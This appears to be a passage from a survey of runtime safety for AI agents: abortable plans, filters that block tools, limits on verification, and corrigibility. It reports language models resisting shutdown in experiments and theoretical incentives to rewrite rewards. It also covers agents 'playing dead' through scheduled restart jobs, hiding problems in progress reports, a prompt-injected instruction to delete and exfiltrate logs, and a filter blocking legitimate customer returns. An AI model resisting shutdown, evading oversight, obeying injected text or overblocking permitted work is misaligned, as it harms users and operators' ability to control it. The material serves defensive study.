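Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 pairings of model and company. With the airline, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two that had done best without POLAR got worse. With the retailer, five of the six models got worse, one by 0.24 points. There, the actions POLAR blocked most often included returning and exchanging delivered goods, which customers may be entitled to request.

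Even the gains with the airline may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues restricted the rules until POLAR blocked nearly every action that would change anything. The score rose by 0.087 points, compared to 0.080 under the full rules. The scores also measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, so the experiment doesn't show whether POLAR made the agents safer.

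TaskVM, the control layer in *Task-State Governance*, leaves more of the decision to the user. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically. Users can also list facts the agent must not change, such as an existing flight booking. A separate program checks new screenshots for changes to those facts, so it can miss effects that do not appear on the screen.

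In an automated test, TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents, one tested three times and the other five, never restored it because they had no restore function. In a study with 37 people, users felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more with TaskVM than with a chat interface, although the agent's results were the same in both. The added trust is justified only if the labels in the preview are correct.

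Systems that can undo external effects remain rare. *Always-On Agents* counted 27 works with rollback, but that count includes restoring an agent's memory and compensating for a half-finished task, so the number that can undo external effects is almost certainly lower. Common tests of agents do not reward this ability. An agent that makes an irreversible payment gets full marks if the payment completes the task, even if it has kept no record that would help anyone trace and repair a mistake.

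### What to do at the irreversible step

One option is to forbid any irreversible step whose harm would exceed the limit. The company could ban instant transfers and make all ten payments by ordinary transfer, so that an abort before 5 p.m. would cost at most $250. But forbidding every action that can't be undone would make many tasks impossible, and the retail tests of POLAR suggest that even a milder rule can block what people legitimately want.

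Zhai and colleagues suggest rearranging tasks so that irreversible steps come later. With a limit of $2,500, the company can call off the alternating plan up to the fourth payment. It could do so only up to the second payment if all the instant transfers came first, but up to the seventh if all the ordinary transfers came first, as long as the bank could still recall them.

However, the planner can't always choose the order of steps. A surgeon has to cut before repairing anything. If two irreversible steps only make sense together, such as selling one house and buying another, one has to come first, and aborting between them leaves a family with two houses or none.

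A system can also ask a person before taking an irreversible step. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that a control system needs more choices than allowing or denying an action, including deferring it until some condition holds and passing the decision to a human. Approval means only that the person has accepted the loss in advance. The step is still irreversible, so the person needs to know what an abort could still recover afterward.

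The system also has to recognize the answer correctly. One version of POLAR looks for a word of consent in the customer's recent messages. Kang and colleagues have not validated this method and warn in particular about negations in other languages.

Finally, engineers can reasonably count finishing the plan as a safe end when a half-finished job is worse than a finished one. If the ten payments were salaries, stopping after the fourth would leave six people unpaid. Stopping the database migration after the agent has deleted the old store would also be worse than finishing it.

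If reaching the goal always counts as safe, every plan that the agent can always complete is abortable by definition, even one that the operators urgently want to stop. If the invoices are forged, finishing would raise the total harm from $4,000 to $10,000. Finishing should therefore meet the same limit on harm as any other way of aborting, with harm values that fit the reason for the abort. The agent may not know that reason, so the manager has to specify in the order whether to recover as much money as possible or to pay everyone who is still waiting.

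## What does the guarantee assume about the model and about the agent?

A car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop if the brakes respond at once. If the command takes half a second to reach them, the car first covers 10 m at full speed, so it needs 50 m. Using a model that ignores the delay, one could correctly prove that the car can stop when it is 45 m from a wall, but the real car would hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

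Engineers who know the delay can model it by including in the state any commands that have been sent but haven't reached the brakes. They know other quantities only within limits. Suppose the brakes may slow the car at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, and the sensors may be wrong by 1 m/s in speed and 2 m in distance. A car measured at 20 m/s may be going 21 m/s, cover 10.5 m before the brakes respond and need another 55 m to stop. Since the distance may also be off by 2 m, the sensors must show at least 68 m to the wall. On a dry road with exact sensors, the car could stop from 50 m, but the controller can't rely on those conditions. Robust invariance proofs likewise cover every system within the assumed bounds, so the certified set shrinks to the states that are safe in all of them.

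Filters that simulate a backup maneuver need such a margin too. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the simulation implicitly assumes a perfect model. They add an unknown disturbance to the equations of motion, with known limits *δ* on its size and *ν* on how fast it can change. Their filter accepts a state only if the simulated maneuver clears every constraint by enough to cover the simulation's possible error.

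Allowing for the worst disturbance at every moment wastes much of the safe region. The controller therefore estimates the current disturbance by comparing how the system moves with how the model says it should. For one simple estimator, the error after *t* seconds is at most

e^(−*λt*) *δ* + (*ν*/*λ*)(1 − e^(−*λt*)),

where *λ* is the speed at which the estimator reacts. With *δ* = 2, *ν* = 0.1 and *λ* = 2, the limit falls from 2 to about 0.3 in the first second and then approaches 0.05. As the estimate improves, the filter can accept more states. But the proof still depends on the two limits, which engineers may have to take from tests or simulations. This estimator also assumes that the controller knows the state exactly. With a noisy sensor, it would mistake some of the noise for a disturbance.

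### A filter built from an agent's logs

Software agents have no equations of motion, so Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, learn a model from logs of earlier runs. Their filter decides which tools an agent may use in each state, so that the probability of irreversible harm during a task stays below a chosen limit. The state is a short list of predicates, which are yes-or-no facts such as whether the agent has permission to write files. The guarantee covers any agent behind the filter, so a company can replace the language model without a new proof. It depends on these assumptions:

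- The predicates capture everything that matters. Once they and the next action are known, the rest of the agent's history says nothing more about what will happen.
- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- An action called HALT, which hands control to a human, leads to a safe end from every state that is not already unsafe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent takes the action.
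- Engineers know every possible outcome of each action, though not how likely it is.

The assumption about HALT already includes much of what must be proved to show that a plan is abortable. It implies that a filter permitting only HALT has zero risk, so the method can always find a filter that meets the limit. After the old store is gone, the database migration would meet the assumption only if HALT also started the separate program that finishes writing the records.

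For each state and action, the method counts the outcomes in the logs and works out which probabilities are compatible with those counts. It then calculates the worst-case risk backward from the end of the task:

*V*ₖ(*s*) = the largest value of Σ *q*(*s*′) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′) over all permitted actions and all compatible probabilities *q*.

Here *V*ₖ(*s*) is the risk with *k* steps left, which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and did no harm in 4,000 logged uses. If this were the only action to estimate, the method would still allow for about a 2% chance of harm at 95% confidence. If the logs contain too few uses of an action, the method assumes the action's worst listed outcome is certain. The method forbids one action at a time until the risk at the start of the task is low enough.

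In a simulated file system, an agent had to change a production file after getting confirmation. It could do harm by giving itself access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a careful agent that never did either. One filter treated the probabilities estimated from them as exact, so it gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, certified zero risk and forbade nothing. With this filter, an adversarial agent did harm in all 200 repetitions of the experiment.

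The robust filter stopped the adversary every time. It forbade only 4.2% of the combinations of state and action, and the careful agent still succeeded in 99% of its runs. A cruder rule, which forbade any combination with fewer than ten logged uses, was equally safe but forbade 80.2%. Engineers had listed the harmful outcomes as possible, so the robust filter could block hazards that were missing from the logs. It would have treated any outcome they left off the list as impossible.

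Baheri and Wei also tested the same filter, without refitting it, on the careful agent and on three small language models at two settings each. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The worst controller did harm in 84.7% of its runs without the filter, but no controller did harm in the 1,050 runs with it. One model also completed its task more often with the filter, in 38.7% of runs instead of 3.3%. When the filter blocked its attempt to skip confirmation and prompted it to choose again, it went back and got the confirmation.

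### Leaving out one fact

The filter works only if the predicates describe the state well enough. To test this, Baheri and Wei removed the predicate that recorded whether the agent had confirmation. States before and after confirmation then looked the same, although the same action could have different consequences in them. Using a statistical test, they found that the outcome depended on the previous state in 4 of the 7 combinations with enough data. With all the predicates included, they found no such dependence in any of 15 combinations.

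Passing the test is weak evidence because the test covers only situations in the logs and checks only for dependence on the previous state. Baheri and Wei conclude that the test can refute a set of predicates but never certify one.

Even a small dependence on history can add as much risk as the whole safety limit allows. If history can change the outcome probabilities by a total of *η*, the certified risk over *T* steps rises by up to *Tη*/2. The file-system task had ten steps and a limit of 5%, so *η* could be at most 0.01. The largest difference in the test with all the predicates was 0.08. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that large, but a real dependence of that size could add 40 percentage points to the risk. The logs therefore can't show that the predicates are good enough for a 5% limit, and engineers have to establish that from how the system works.

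### What no verifier can decide

Baheri and Wei do not have to predict the agent, because their proof covers everything the filter permits. No general method can predict what every agent will do. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents that can ask a computer to run any program for any length of time. An agent counts as unsafe if it ever requests a dangerous program. Suppose an agent runs some program *P* and, if *P* finishes, requests a program that wipes a company's servers. The agent is unsafe exactly if *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no algorithm can classify all such agents correctly. Any certification method that never approves an unsafe agent must therefore fail to approve some safe ones.

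In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) applies the same argument to corrigibility, roughly an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether an agent that can run indefinitely will ever violate corrigibility.

The theorems in *Pandora's Toolbox* are narrower than its title. They leave room to verify a particular simple agent, such as a backup policy that only brakes, and Franco and Gershenson say they do not rule out safe agents. They prove that no filter can block every program with a given dangerous behavior and let all other programs through. A filter can block all the dangerous programs if it also blocks some harmless ones, as Baheri and Wei's does. A list of approved tools is not enough if one of them is an interpreter, because the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data.

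Real agents have limited memory, and their tools usually have time limits. If a program can also recognize dangerous requests, simulation can determine whether the agent will ever make one, because the agent must eventually halt or repeat an earlier situation. But a memory of ten entries with a hundred possible values each has 10²⁰ possible contents. Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time.

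For a fixed number of steps, Nayebi states the more optimistic result that a randomized check can efficiently decide whether the probability of a violation is zero. The published proof does not establish this, because its procedure simulates many runs and returns "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. An agent that commits a violation in 1% of runs would almost certainly pass. Sampling supports only weaker claims. For example, 300 independent runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, provided the agent behaves the same way outside the tests.

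Certifying each agent separately also does not certify the group. Franco and Gershenson describe two agents that are safe alone but unsafe together. One only sends a number, and the other runs a dangerous program only when it receives that number.

The set-based readings of "abortable" avoid the problem of prediction because they require only that some way of acting leads to safety in the model. A computer can determine whether this holds if the model has finitely many states, but the result does not show that the agent will act that way.

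### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent that can always reach safety may decide not to, or may disable the abort button before anyone presses it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyze this with a model in which the agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent responds. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend with it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when the user does. They set three conditions:

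- **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance.** The human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect a better result from shutdown than from letting the agent continue. The agent must not undermine this, for example by deceiving them.
- **Caution.** The expected value of shutting the agent down is at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

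If all three hold, the agent's work has a non-negative expected value. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, the human asks the agent to shut down and it complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which has a non-negative expected value because of caution.

Requiring caution prevents an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. The migration agent becomes indispensable, perhaps unintentionally, when it deletes the old store, and a vigilant operator would then let it continue.

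The set-based readings require a safe way out of every state the plan may reach, whereas caution requires only that shutdown go well on average. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 unit in 99% of cases and −50 in the other 1%. The expected value is 0.49, so the agent is cautious even though shutdown does serious harm in some states. If the rare outcome were worth −100, the expected value would be −0.01 and the agent would not be cautious. Whether an agent passes the test therefore depends heavily on how bad rare disasters are assumed to be. An agent can also fail the test when its plan is abortable. If every abort costs $50 and brings no benefit, the expected value is negative, but a company that accepts losses of up to $2,500 would still count the end state as safe.

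Vigilance and caution are hard to check because both depend on what the human really values, which nobody can write down completely. Shutdown also needs a careful definition. Carey and Everitt write that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user, which is close to an abort.

Obedience has to hold even for requests that the human never makes in practice, so tests can miss failures. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. For agents that come close to maximizing a known reward, they prove that a small enough change in the setting raises the upper bound on the average time to shutdown by less than one step. The proof excludes agents that "play dead" by entering a state that looks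 like shutdown but that they can leave. If a change creates such a state, an agent that used to shut down may never do so, however small the change is. For example, a software agent might close its session but leave a scheduled job to restart it.

### Would an agent resist?

Nayebi gives a theoretical reason to expect resistance from agents that maximize the total of a single reward, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose such an agent can get at most 1 per step, and each step's reward counts 90% as much as the previous one's. Honest work is then worth at most 10, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent can rewrite its own reward to give 2.1 per step forever, doing so is worth 21. Nayebi's environments also contain disasters that the reward wrongly counts as positive. No single reward makes the agent corrigible in every environment with these features. The theorem does not show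 that a particular trained system maximizes a reward in this way or has a chance to rewrite it.

Nayebi proposes giving the agent five separate goals, weighted so that the task never outweighs the safety goals. The agent should wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and only then pursue its task. In a model with one decision, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval. For longer tasks, Nayebi's proof requires each step's reward to count for less than half as much as the previous one's, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Nayebi suggests limiting the rewards of agents that give future rewards more weight, but does not prove that this is enough.

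In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that resistance is as likely as such arguments suggest, at least when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad examines a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, according to which, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the results of staying on will prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad objects that the theorem ignores the effect of the shutdown request itself. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk but still drop it when asked. Similarly, an agent that is asked to shut down learns that continuing may be harmful, and if it cares about people's wishes, it has a reason to comply.

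Thorstad also reviews experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else. In a follow-up by a Google DeepMind team, three leading models stopped resisting when the prompt explained how to comply.

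Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, since no serious harm was at stake in the task and clearer instructions mostly worked. That seems right, but an operator who relies on the agent to carry out an abort needs evidence that refusal is rare in every state the plan may reach. Tests whose results changed with a few words in the prompt do not provide that evidence. Nayebi's theorem does not show that real agents will refuse either, so the agent's cooperation remains an assumption.

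Training agents to cooperate may also make them perform worse. Thorstad discusses a method that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a simple game, such an agent chooses the longer run only about half the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect there.

### Taking the agent out of the proof

An external backup controller can make an abort possible without the agent's cooperation. If a shielding filter keeps the system in states from which this controller can, on its own, bring it to the safe set in time, an abort works after every step. This holds whether the agent is confused, hostile or obedient, because the proof treats its choice among the permitted actions like a disturbance.

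The filter needs a larger margin if the agent might accelerate before the brake acts. Suppose an emergency brake takes half a second to act, and until then the agent can accelerate the car at 3 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car reaches 21.5 m/s and covers 10.4 m before the brake acts, then needs another 46.2 m to stop. The filter therefore has to start the brake at least 56.6 m from the wall, compared with 50 m if the agent only holds its speed.

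The external controller can guarantee an abort only if the agent cannot change the filter, block the abort signal or act through a channel that the filter does not monitor. The controller also needs its own actuators or permissions, and its model must include the relevant delays and disturbances. A code interpreter could let the agent bypass the filter even if the backup controller worked perfectly.

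If these conditions hold, operators don't have to trust the agent to obey an abort command, but they still need to know when to give one. If the agent writes the only progress reports they see, it can hide a problem without interfering with the abort mechanism. Operators therefore need measurements that the agent cannot alter, or an independent monitor that starts the abort automatically.
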